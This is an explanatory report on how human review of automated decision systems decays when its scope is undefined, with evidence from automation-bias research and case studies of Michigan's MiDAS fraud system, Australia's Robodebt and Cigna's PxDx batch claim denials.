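# How human oversight of automated controls weakens when its scope is undefined

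## What human review of an automated control has to specify

An automated control is any rule, program or AI model that blocks, approves, flags or decides cases without a person acting on each one. Organisations use these controls for many routine decisions, such as holding back a card payment that looks like fraud, refusing an insurance claim or marking a benefit claimant as a suspect. A control can be as simple as "refuse any invoice without an order number" or as complicated as a large language model that reads the whole file.

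These controls make mistakes, so the organisations that run them generally have people check the results. Human review is a person's check of an automated control's output, before or after the output takes effect. Human oversight is wider and covers everyone who monitors, corrects or can stop the system, including the engineer who tracks its error rate over a year and the director who can switch it off. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a multidisciplinary framework, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity that must be assigned to particular people who are trained for it, and that works if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. They also note that people often propose oversight as a safeguard, while "what such oversight should entail is typically unspecified".

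"A clerk reviews every decision" can describe ten minutes with the file open or one click on a button marked Approve, and both leave the same entry in the log. A customer or court told that a person checked the decision will probably imagine the longer review. Approving output without examining it is called rubber-stamping.

### Before, during and after the action

An accounts office might receive 10,000 supplier invoices a month. A program compares each invoice with the order and the delivery note, then passes it for payment or blocks it. A person can review the payments at three points. With approval, no payment goes out until a clerk presses a button. With monitoring, a clerk watches the payments during the run and can halt them. With auditing, someone checks a few hundred paid invoices afterwards, without time pressure.

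Much depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If a clerk who must approve each payment falls asleep, payments stop and a colleague soon asks why. If the clerk only monitors payments, they continue, and from outside the sleeping clerk looks the same as one who found no fault. An audit can't prevent a bad payment, but it may recover the money and can reveal patterns that no single invoice shows, such as the program paying a supplier twice under two spellings of its name. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight along roughly similar lines, into real-time work on single outputs, "systemic" work in which developers study the system's behaviour in aggregate and retrain or redesign it, and compliance work by officers who enforce regulations and contracts.

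When clerks rubber-stamp approvals, the approval step in effect becomes poor monitoring, because they click approve whether or not they have looked at the item.

### Seven questions

An instruction to "review" leaves most of the job open. Seven questions close it, and the answers together make up the review scope. In the accounts office they might run like this:

1. Which cases does the reviewer see? Every invoice over £5,000, every one the program blocks, and a random one in fifty of the rest.
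2. What question does the reviewer answer? "Did we order these goods, receive them and agree this price?"
3. What evidence does the reviewer have? The order, the signed delivery note and the bank details from the supplier's last payment, on one screen.
4. How much time does each case get? Three minutes, which makes about 120 invoices a day.
5. What power does the reviewer have? The clerk can stop a payment without asking anyone.
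6. When must the reviewer escalate? Any change of bank details goes to the finance manager, however innocent it looks.
7. Who checks the reviewer? Each month a supervisor mixes twenty invoices with known faults into the queue and counts how many the clerk stops. (This is a seeded test.)

The answers constrain one another. A clerk who reviews 120 invoices a day gets through about 2,400 in a month of twenty working days, so an office that wants every invoice reviewed needs either four or five clerks or a different answer to the first or fourth question. An office that has never written the answers down doesn't notice this conflict, and its clerks end up spending less time on each invoice.

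The question put to the reviewer needs more care than it usually gets. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about operators in automated factories and cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a computer can apply fully specified rules faster than a person can, and across more variables, so no human can check in real time that it is following them correctly. A person can only judge whether its decisions seem "acceptable" at some higher level. She asked on what basis the person could accept or reject the computer's answer if the organisation brought it in because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, and she called the task impossible. The clerk's question in the list above avoids this problem because it concerns the goods and the price, which the clerk can look up, rather than the program's workings.

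*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists carried out a review with several of the seven answers missing. They received a sample solution and 82 student answers marked by an AI model, and had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The organisers explained that the university's examination rules required a person to check the marks and identify possible errors, but left the participants to work out how. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. When asked what they needed, the groups listed a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks among their main requests. Four small groups reporting on their own experience are limited evidence, but the participants knew the subject and had good reason to take the exercise seriously.

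The same paper adopts four conditions from earlier work that an overseer has to meet: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which a drunk or exhausted overseer lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. A review scope can supply the power, the evidence and a tolerable workload, but not the intention. A seeded test may reveal that the intention has gone.

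### Trusting the machine too much, and too little

Researchers had studied reviewers of this kind for decades before AI models arrived, mostly in process plants and aircraft. Bainbridge noticed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that they couldn't work out how to automate. One of these tasks is watching the automation. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened, and concluded that monitoring for rare abnormalities is "humanly impossible". An alarm has to do the monitoring, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The traditional remedy for inattention was to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers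 without noticing what they are."

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished three ways people and automation go wrong together. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard to its effects on the people around it, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. Human review with no defined scope fits the definition of abuse fairly well.

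Later researchers usually distinguish two forms of misuse, automation bias and automation complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss a problem the system did not flag, despite other available evidence. Following a wrong recommendation is an error of commission, and missing an unflagged problem is an error of omission. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it usually works. In the accounts office, a clerk commits an error of commission by paying an invoice marked "matched" when the delivery note open on the screen shows only half the goods. A clerk who no longer opens delivery notes has become complacent. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey argued that bias and complacency overlap and may be different manifestations of the same underlying processes. They found both in experts as well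 as novices, and thought neither was easy to correct through training.

The psychologist Linda Skitka published the best-known early test in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes a study that matches it in design and results. Eighty students flew eight short trials on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, and they also had to press buttons when gauges went into the red or the aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

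The aided students missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events on the same gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the aided students followed it about 65% of the time, although the correct information was on the screen.

The students made errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it announced events about 81% of the time, when the real figure was 94%, and all of them remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that professional pilots in a simulator also acted against their stated beliefs. When a false message announced an engine fire, virtually all of them shut down the engine without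 confirmation from the five other fire indicators available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots indicated that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Skitka then tested ways to reduce these errors with 144 more students, working alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Working in pairs, seeing the on-screen reminder and being told to verify made no difference. Only the lesson about errors helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group told that they could verify. The lesson did not help with events that the aid failed to announce. The participants were undergraduates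 earning course credit, and a finance clerk whose career is at stake may do better. Still, the result casts doubt on any review policy that says only "staff must check the system's output".

Alberdi et al. (2009), writing about alerting systems in health care, objected to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a fault of attitude. They argued that this leads managers to respond with training or a new procedure, although the errors have several causes and these remedies do not address all of them.

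Disuse is the opposite failure and gets less attention. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before running aground. The example of disuse is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

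False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who ignore how rare the target event is. Suppose that ten of the office's 10,000 invoices are fraudulent, and that a fraud detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 3% of the honest ones. The clerk then receives nine real frauds among about 300 false alarms, and could clear every flag unread and be right 97% of the time. A clerk who did this would be acting out of distrust of the detector, but the record of their work would look much like a complacent clerk's.

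### When review removes more errors than it adds

Reviewers make two kinds of mistake, and most discussions of review count only one. They let wrong outputs through, and they "correct" outputs that were right. Let N be the number of cases, e the share that the automated control gets wrong, d the catch rate (the share of those errors that the reviewer detects and corrects) and f the false correction rate (the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes). If the reviewer looks at everything, the errors left at the end are:

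N·e·(1−d) + N·(1−e)·f

The left-hand term counts the machine's errors that the reviewer missed, and the right-hand term counts the errors the reviewer introduced. Without review there would be N·e errors, so review reduces the total only if e·d is greater than (1−e)·f.

Take the 10,000 invoices and let the program get 2% of them wrong, which makes 200 errors and 9,800 correct results.

| Catch rate | False correction rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Total left |
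|---|---|---|---|---|
| no review | no review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 80% | 1% | 40 | 98 | 138 |
| 20% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 258 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 160 | about 10 | about 170 |

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct invoices reduces the total to 138 errors, most of which the reviewer introduced. If the catch rate falls to 20%, the total rises to 258, more than with no review. At this false correction rate, the reviewer has to catch 49% of errors to break even. In the last row, the reviewer still catches only 20% of errors but makes fewer false corrections, so the review reduces the total somewhat.

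If the software improves until it errs on less than about 1% of invoices, a reviewer whose false correction rate stays at 1% can no longer reduce the total number of errors, even by catching every one the software makes.

The choice of which invoices to review also affects the total number of errors. Suppose the program can pick out 1,000 doubtful invoices that contain half of its errors. A clerk who reviews only these, still catching 80% of errors and wrongly changing 1% of correct invoices, misses 20 errors and introduces 9. Another 100 errors remain in the invoices the clerk doesn't review. The total is 129, slightly fewer than the 138 from full review, for a tenth of the work.

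The simulator experiment fits the same formula only loosely. The aid was wrong or silent on 12 events in 100. By Skitka's averages, the aided students handled about 47% of those 12 correctly and made errors on about 5.6% of the other 88. That makes 11.3 errors, compared with 12 for a machine that simply followed the aid's prompts and 16.3 for students working unaided. The aid therefore reduced the students' errors considerably, but the students did barely better than the machine would have. Many of their errors on the other 88 events probably happened because they were busy with the joystick rather than because they misjudged the aid, much as a clerk might miss something when the telephone rings.

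The formula treats all errors as equal, though they seldom are. An office that thinks paying a forged £50,000 invoice is twenty times as bad as delaying a genuine one by a week should multiply e·d by twenty before comparing. The formula also does not distinguish errors that a reviewer cannot catch, however attentive. If an order contains the wrong price, the program and the clerk will both compare the invoice with the order and approve it. The catch rate is zero for such shared errors, which the reviewer and the machine both make because they apply the same rule or use the same data.

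### How an undefined review might decay

The report has not yet explained why a catch rate would fall from 80% to 20% in a working office with decent staff. A plausible explanation has four steps, starting with an office that tells its clerks to review every invoice but gives no further instructions.

Errors are rare. At a 2% error rate, a clerk who approves everything unread is right 49 times out of 50 and quickly learns this. The clerk's attention declines first, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. Airport screeners face a harder version of this problem because the weapons they look for almost never appear. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have independent grounds to rely on it. Each uneventful use increases reliance, and severe failures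 are too rare to correct it. Their perspective article proposes the concept but includes no measurements of its own.

Stopping a payment also takes more work than approving it. A clerk who stops one has to write a note, and will probably get a call from the supplier and perhaps another from the department waiting for the goods. Approving takes one click. If the approval was wrong, the office may find out in eight months, or never, and by then few people will remember who approved it. Even a conscientious clerk will learn to act only on the doubts that seem worth the trouble, and let milder ones pass.

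The office never set a review time for each invoice, so the time depends on how many invoices each clerk has to clear. Managers can easily count invoices cleared but not errors caught, so the number cleared becomes the target. Suppose five clerks each start with 100 invoices a day, which allows a little over three and a half minutes per invoice. Two leave, and the office doesn't replace them because the queue is still empty by evening. The remaining clerks now have well under three minutes per invoice, though nobody decided that this was enough time.

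The most damage comes in the last step, when managers read the accumulated approvals as evidence that the payments are sound. A perfect reviewer would approve 98% of these invoices, and one who approved everything without checking would approve 100%. Few managers would notice the difference, and those who did might take the higher rate as a sign that the program works well. So the office drops the quarterly audit, or stops comparing its books with the suppliers' statements, reasoning that a person already checks every invoice. Those were the only sources of information about the catch rate. The program's owners, hearing of hardly any corrections, may extend it to larger sums. If a large bad payment then goes out, the clerk's name is on it. Gaube and colleagues warn of such oversight structures, which give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

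At that stage the office is worse off than if it had never had a review, because without the review it would have kept the audit. This is true even if the clerks introduce no errors of their own.

All of this is a hypothesis. Each step is plausible, but the steps may not follow from one another, and other explanations would produce the same bad payments. The clerks may have lost the skill of reading an invoice because a machine now does it (deskilling), in which case clearer instructions would help little. Or the program may be so much better than the clerks that deferring to it was reasonable, and the mistake was to promise anyone a human check. Welfare agencies, insurers, banks, hospitals, airports and software firms have all put people in the clerks' position, and their records can be used to test the hypothesis. It would count against the hypothesis if an undefined review went on catching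 errors for years, or if a fully specified review decayed anyway. The simulator experiment is already some evidence of the second. Skitka's students knew which events to watch for, had perfectly reliable evidence and could press the button themselves, but they still missed 41% of the events the aid failed to announce. However, they also had to operate a joystick, and nobody had told them how much attention to give the gauges.

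## Michigan's unemployment fraud system, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). MiDAS looked for claimants whose records didn't match their employers' records, decided whether they had committed fraud, set the penalty and began collecting it. It handled many cases without anyone looking at them, but staff took some part in others. The agency later re-examined both kinds, which allows a rough comparison of automated findings with and without human review.

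MiDAS cost more than $47 million and replaced a 30-year-old system. Around the same time, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The state's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had reported that staff were reluctant to declare a claimant fraudulent because they thought it "too punitive on the claimant", and recommended reversing that culture. People want reviewers in large part because they will hesitate before a harsh decision, but the consultants treated that hesitation as a problem to correct.

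### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

Five claimants accused of fraud sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked in its December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. To establish fraud under Michigan law, the agency had to show that a claimant's intentional and material false statement or omission had caused an overpayment. MiDAS calculated the overpayment and used a form to determine whether the claimant had intended to mislead the agency.

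The agency worked out weekly earnings from the wages that employers report each quarter. It asked employers to split the total across the 13 weeks, and if an employer didn't, MiDAS split it evenly. Undark gives the example of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before he lost his job at the start of February. The agency divided the sum by 13 and concluded that he had earned $723.62 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when he was out of work and drawing benefits. If he worked for five weeks, he earned about $1,880 in each and nothing in the other eight. Both patterns give the same quarterly total, so the agency couldn't tell from the employer's report which was true.

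When MiDAS found that a claimant had wages and benefits in the same quarter, it sent a questionnaire by post or to the claimant's online account. Claimants who were sent it online got an email telling them to check for correspondence, but the email didn't mention fraud. MiDAS searched claims going back six years, and many recipients had found work long before and had little reason to look.

The questionnaire had two questions: whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits. The second had a list of preset answers. Anyone who ticked "I needed the money" received a finding of intentional fraud, even after answering no to the first question. So did anyone who ticked the answers about someone else filing or reporting for them, or who failed to reply within 10 days, or 14 by post. The agency called these if-then rules "logic trees",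 and none of them could determine what a claimant had intended.

The penalty was twice the overpayment if that was under $500 and four times if it was more, with interest at 1% a month. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that MiDAS demanded the money and intercepted tax refunds, and if those didn't cover the debt the agency took part of the claimant's wages. One of the five plaintiffs had supposedly earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. The agency claimed back $362 for each week, $4,706 in all, and added a penalty of $18,824. (She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, but averaging would produce the same row of identical wages for an honest claimant.)

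People who learned of the debt late had trouble finding anyone who could correct it. The manager of the overpayment collection unit had no power to stop collection. Her staff told callers with questions about the finding itself to hang up and call customer service. Undark cites a state audit that found the agency left about 90% of more than 260,000 calls unanswered in one month of 2014.

### What the staff did with their cases

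A MiDAS case passed through stages such as "pending fact finding" and "determination issued". The record for each stage listed either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant the program had advanced the case automatically. Staff could do any step except generate the questionnaire. When they made the fraud decision themselves, they used the same logic trees as the program.

The consultants, CSG, had suggested a different design, according to the same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* (FAST built MiDAS). The program would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. An examiner who agreed could proceed, but one who disagreed would need a manager's approval. Even this milder design would have made it more work to clear a claimant the program had flagged for fraud than to confirm the finding.

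Two people reviewed Michelle Davison's case. The agency mailed her questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived, and a later notice to the same address came back undeliverable. In December 2014 she phoned and gave the address of a homeless shelter. The agency never sent the questionnaire again, and in January 2015 it found that she had committed fraud. A claims examiner swore that he had decided the case on the information available at the time and that his manager had approved the decision. The agency already had the returned letter and the new address when it made that finding, but under the logic tree only her failure to reply counted. She won her appeal in 2017.

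In another case, an employee typed a claimant's old handwritten answers into MiDAS and opened the file. About four hours later, MiDAS closed it with a finding of fraud. One employee swore that she had decided this case. Another testified that she saw no sign of automatic adjudication, and the district court called that testimony remarkable.

The agency gave conflicting figures for how many fraud findings a person had reviewed. In one lawsuit, it estimated that only about 14.8% of its findings had potentially come from automatic adjudication. In 2017, it counted 64% as made by computer alone. Nobody had defined what counted as human involvement, and an employee who had only entered a form could be counted as a reviewer.

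### What the state found when it looked again

The 2017 count comes from *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published in August 2017. It covers the 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that claimants had not appealed. Appeals had resolved another 4,955. The agency published the reversals as percentages, so the counts here are approximate.

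| How the agency made the finding | Findings re-examined | Reversed | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 (85%) | about 6,000 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 (44%) | about 12,700 |

On these figures, the investigators seem to have halved the error rate, but the cases were not randomly assigned. The US Department of Labor reported that most of the intent findings it examined were made automatically because the claimant hadn't returned the questionnaire. State reviewers later overturned every finding based on a missing reply. Such findings were probably more common in the computer-only group, which would have given it a higher reversal rate even if the investigators had made no difference.

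The table also omits flags that investigators reviewed and dropped, because it only includes cases that ended in a fraud penalty. The share of wrong flags they caught therefore cannot be calculated from it. Suppose 85 of every 100 flags they received were wrong, the same rate as in the computer-only findings, and they never dropped a correct one. To finish with 44% wrong, they must have dropped about 73 of the 85, or 86%. If instead only 44% of the flags they received were wrong and they approved every one, they caught none, but the table would look the same.

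Under the generous version, investigators would have received about 84,000 flags and dropped about 62,000. That seems like a lot for an agency that had just laid off hundreds of fraud staff, so the true catch rate was probably well below 86%.

The 93% error rate usually quoted for MiDAS is correct for the first batch of cases the agency re-examined, in 2016, all of which were computer-only. The agency found no fraud in 20,965 of those 22,427 cases, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported. The law professor Rachael Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, applies the 93% to all of the more than 60,000 findings, which would make about 56,000 of them wrong. The full count is about 44,100 reversals, or 70%.

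Claimants could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. According to the agency, in most reversed cases the claimant had received benefits without being entitled to them but had not intended to defraud anyone. A claimant who was overpaid $1,000 without intending fraud owed $1,000, but a fraud finding raised the bill to $5,000 plus interest.

### The investigators inherited the machine's method

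The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report from May 2017, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, covers roughly 28,000 fraud findings with "some level of staff involvement". By then the agency had re-examined 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. It must have sorted its cases differently in August, when it counted 22,589 as referred to an investigator.

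In 72% of those reversals, about 4,950 cases, the finding was based on wages averaged over a quarter. In another 15%, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, it considered information that had arrived after the original decision, and in 5% it found no overpayment.

Suppose an investigator opens a file like Grifka's, which shows wages of $723.62 for a week in March and a benefit payment for the same week. The investigator correctly finds that the two conflict, and the division by 13 behind the wage figure is also correct. The only mistake is the assumption that the claimant worked in March, which is built into the wage figure. This is a shared error, so its catch rate in the review formula is zero. The investigator would need a payslip or a phone call to find the mistake, not more time with the file. The speed of review, the central issue in the health insurer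 Cigna's batch denials of medical claims, therefore doesn't matter here.

Employers had the weekly figures, but the agency admitted that these were often difficult to get. It had treated the lack of an answer as permission to use the average. During the re-examination, it reversed findings based on the average unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Some of the people it cleared this way may well have worked while claiming. The agency's statement that most claimants had been overpaid is also less certain for these cases, because it couldn't tell which benefits were wrong without knowing which weeks a person had worked.

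Staff and program shared the rule about silence too, as Davison's case shows.

Michigan doesn't fit the hypothesis of a decaying review very well. The staff review doesn't seem to have got worse over time, since it couldn't have caught these errors even on its first day. The logic trees supplied both the question for reviewers and the evidence, but neither was adequate. The question should have been whether the person meant to deceive the agency, and the evidence should have included something that MiDAS had not produced. There also seems to have been no routine check on the reviewers.

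Staff eventually noticed the problem by looking at the number of fraud findings, which revealed what case-by-case review could not. In its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the district court wrote that employees warned the agency's director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had automatic findings switched off in August 2015. An agency lawyer testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". Another sign was the state's fund of unemployment penalties and interest, which Michigan Public (2016) reported had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million. Gaube and colleagues would call monitoring such totals systemic oversight.

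### Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake over a longer period, from 2015 to 2019, in a government scheme known as Robodebt that sought to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. The scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly across the year. A student who earned A$13,000 over one summer and nothing else that year would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, a researcher who reported to the official inquiry pointed out that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results.

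The Australian department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. It used the mismatches to choose about 20,000 files a year, and a compliance officer searched each one for relevant information. Robodebt largely removed the officer, so a mismatch that had been a reason to investigate became the basis of a debt. Michigan kept some of its officers but let them treat the mismatch as proof. The district court made the same distinction when it accepted averaging as a way to investigate an overpayment but called a fraud finding based on averaging alone "neither fair nor impartial".

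The Australian government has paid far more for its error than Michigan has. On 23 June 2026, a federal judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, on top of an earlier A$112 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost of the scheme at more than A$2.4 billion. The new payments are due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September, parliament passed a bill to exempt them from tax and income tests.

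### Does the new review work?

Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud findings in Michigan. The state later passed a law against findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified, so a person has to verify each one. Read strictly, the word "solely" would also rule out many earlier findings in which a person made the decision but the computer's discrepancy was the only evidence.

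The US Department of Labor's ban on averaged wages as proof may have done more good than the requirement that a person be involved. Without the averaging cases, and assuming the other outcomes stayed the same, the May 2017 batch would have had about 1,920 reversals among 9,500 findings, a rate of 20% instead of 47.5%. The difference is a rough indication of how much of the staff's error rate came from a single rule.

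Compensation took much longer. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people can usually claim damages when state officials violate their rights under the state constitution. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants, according to Gretchen Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still collecting on old findings if the claimant had missed the 30-day appeal deadline, even if the notice had never arrived.

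There is little evidence on how well the staff now catch errors. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed, but that figure isn't limited to fraud cases, and claimants often bring new facts to a hearing. A December 2023 state audit found that the agency had not programmed its fraud software correctly. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the agency had set the penalty wrongly or not at all in 84% of 25 sampled misrepresentation cases. In its reply, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), the agency said it had dealt with the problems.

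Twenty-five cases is a small sample, and the auditors were mostly concerned with money that the state had failed to collect. Still, a reviewer with the file open should notice a wrong penalty, and in about 21 of the 25 cases either nobody noticed the error or nobody corrected it. Nobody seems to have published a count of people wrongly found to have committed fraud since 2015.

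## Cigna's batch denials of medical claims

Former employees of Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, say that company doctors denied hundreds of thousands of claims without opening a file, whereas Michigan's investigators had a file in front of them.

Cigna covers or administers health plans for about 18 million people. After a patient has a test, the doctor or laboratory bills Cigna, which can refuse to pay if it considers the test medically unnecessary. Many states require a doctor to review the claim before an insurer refuses it on those grounds, and Cigna employs doctors, called medical directors, to do this. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, which it reported with The Capitol Forum. The article drew on internal company records and interviews with former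 staff.

### How a mismatch became a denial

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Every claim carries one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure, and the software checks the claim against it. Cigna automatically pays claims whose codes match and sends the rest to a medical director, who must sign a claim for it to be denied.

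Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who helped to develop PxDx after joining Cigna in 2010, explained the economics to ProPublica. In an ordinary denial, staff enter the claim, a nurse screens it and a medical director reviews it. Former executives said this process could cost up to a few hundred dollars, so paying for a cheap test made more sense than denying the claim.

PxDx changed that calculation. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list, which it then paid for without review. It added the test after its staff estimated that the system would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review could easily have cost more than that, so denying the claims was worthwhile only if the doctor's part cost next to nothing.

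One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Muney said that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a July 2023 press release, Cigna (2023) complained of "recent media misrepresentations". Its web page *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment. According to Cigna, the tool covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and 94% of the claims that go through it are paid automatically. Cigna says the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. It also says that doctors who used the wrong diagnosis code can correct it and resubmit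 the claim, and that in-network patients should not get a bill.

Paying 94% of claims without review is a real benefit. If the share was the same in early 2022, 300,000 denials in two months would mean that PxDx processed about 5 million claims and paid about 4.7 million of them without anyone having to look. Few people would want a doctor to check the paid claims, and the dispute is about the other 6%.

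### A hundred hours

According to documents ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, or two and a half 40-hour weeks for one doctor.

The table shows how many full-time doctors the same work would take at slower speeds, assuming each spends 320 hours on it over two months.

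| Time per claim | Total for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 78 |

The average could include a few careful reviews among many quick ones, but there wasn't time for many careful ones. A hundred hours is enough for 1,200 five-minute reviews, which is one for every 250 denials and leaves no time for the other 249.

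Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit over PxDx summarised their positions, it called the figure inaccurate but didn't offer another. The number of denials per doctor gives a limit that doesn't depend on it. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, about 60,000 a month. If she had worked on nothing else for all 320 hours, she would have had nine and a half seconds for each. (These counts come from an internal spreadsheet too. Former Cigna doctors said that they represented denials, and Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them.)

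Neither Cigna nor ProPublica mentions any rule about how long a claim should take, but medical directors received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. By Muney's account, PxDx never included a real review, so oversight doesn't seem to have weakened over time as the clerks' checks did in the imaginary accounts office.

A written time budget would still have made a difference, because somebody would have had to justify it. At five minutes per claim, Cigna would have had to hire dozens of doctors. Muney said that reviewing each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. Cigna could have afforded one second per claim, but anyone who read the procedure could then have asked whether a doctor was deciding anything. Some executives did wonder whether such fast denials were legal, according to a former official who helped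 conceive the programme. He said the legal department approved the idea.

### What would a slower review have caught?

Cigna's fullest description of the directors' work is in the scheduling report. A medical director looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and approved the denial if they agreed that the service was unnecessary. Comparing this description with ProPublica's account gives the following answers to the seven questions about review scope.

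| Question | Cigna's account | ProPublica's account |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases? | Claims whose codes don't match | The same |
| What question? | Was the service medically unnecessary? | None in practice |
| What evidence? | The codes, the coverage policy and basic claim information | No patient records |
| How much time? | No figure | 1.2 seconds on average |
| What power? | To approve the denial or not | To sign denials in batches |
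| When to escalate? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who checks the reviewer? | Not stated | A monthly count of cases handled |

Even by Cigna's account, the doctor had little information to review. The software had already compared the two codes with the policy, so a doctor who only repeated the comparison would make the same errors, as Michigan's investigators did with averaged wages. If a clinic's billing clerk typed the wrong diagnosis code for a patient who needed a vitamin D test, the doctor could not find the mistake without the patient's notes, even after five minutes with the claim. Cigna advises resubmitting with a corrected code, which implies that such mistakes sometimes happen.

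Giving a reviewer more evidence may not be enough either, as the case of Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor, suggests. In 2021 his physician ordered a $350 vitamin D test because he had persistent bone pain. The test found a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show a previously documented deficiency, which he could hardly have had without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The second Cigna doctor must have had more information than the first, but seems to have checked the records against the policy instead of considering whether the symptoms justified a test. This is a single case, and reporters chose it because it went badly.

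Few patients get as far as he did. In one document Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would be about 15,000 out of 300,000. Former executives said that many patients pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble. A patient in Cigna's network who never receives a bill has even less reason to appeal, and the clinic or laboratory absorbs the loss. So a low appeal rate says little about how many denials were right. (Resubmitted claims may not count as appeals, so 5% probably understates how many people challenge a denial.)

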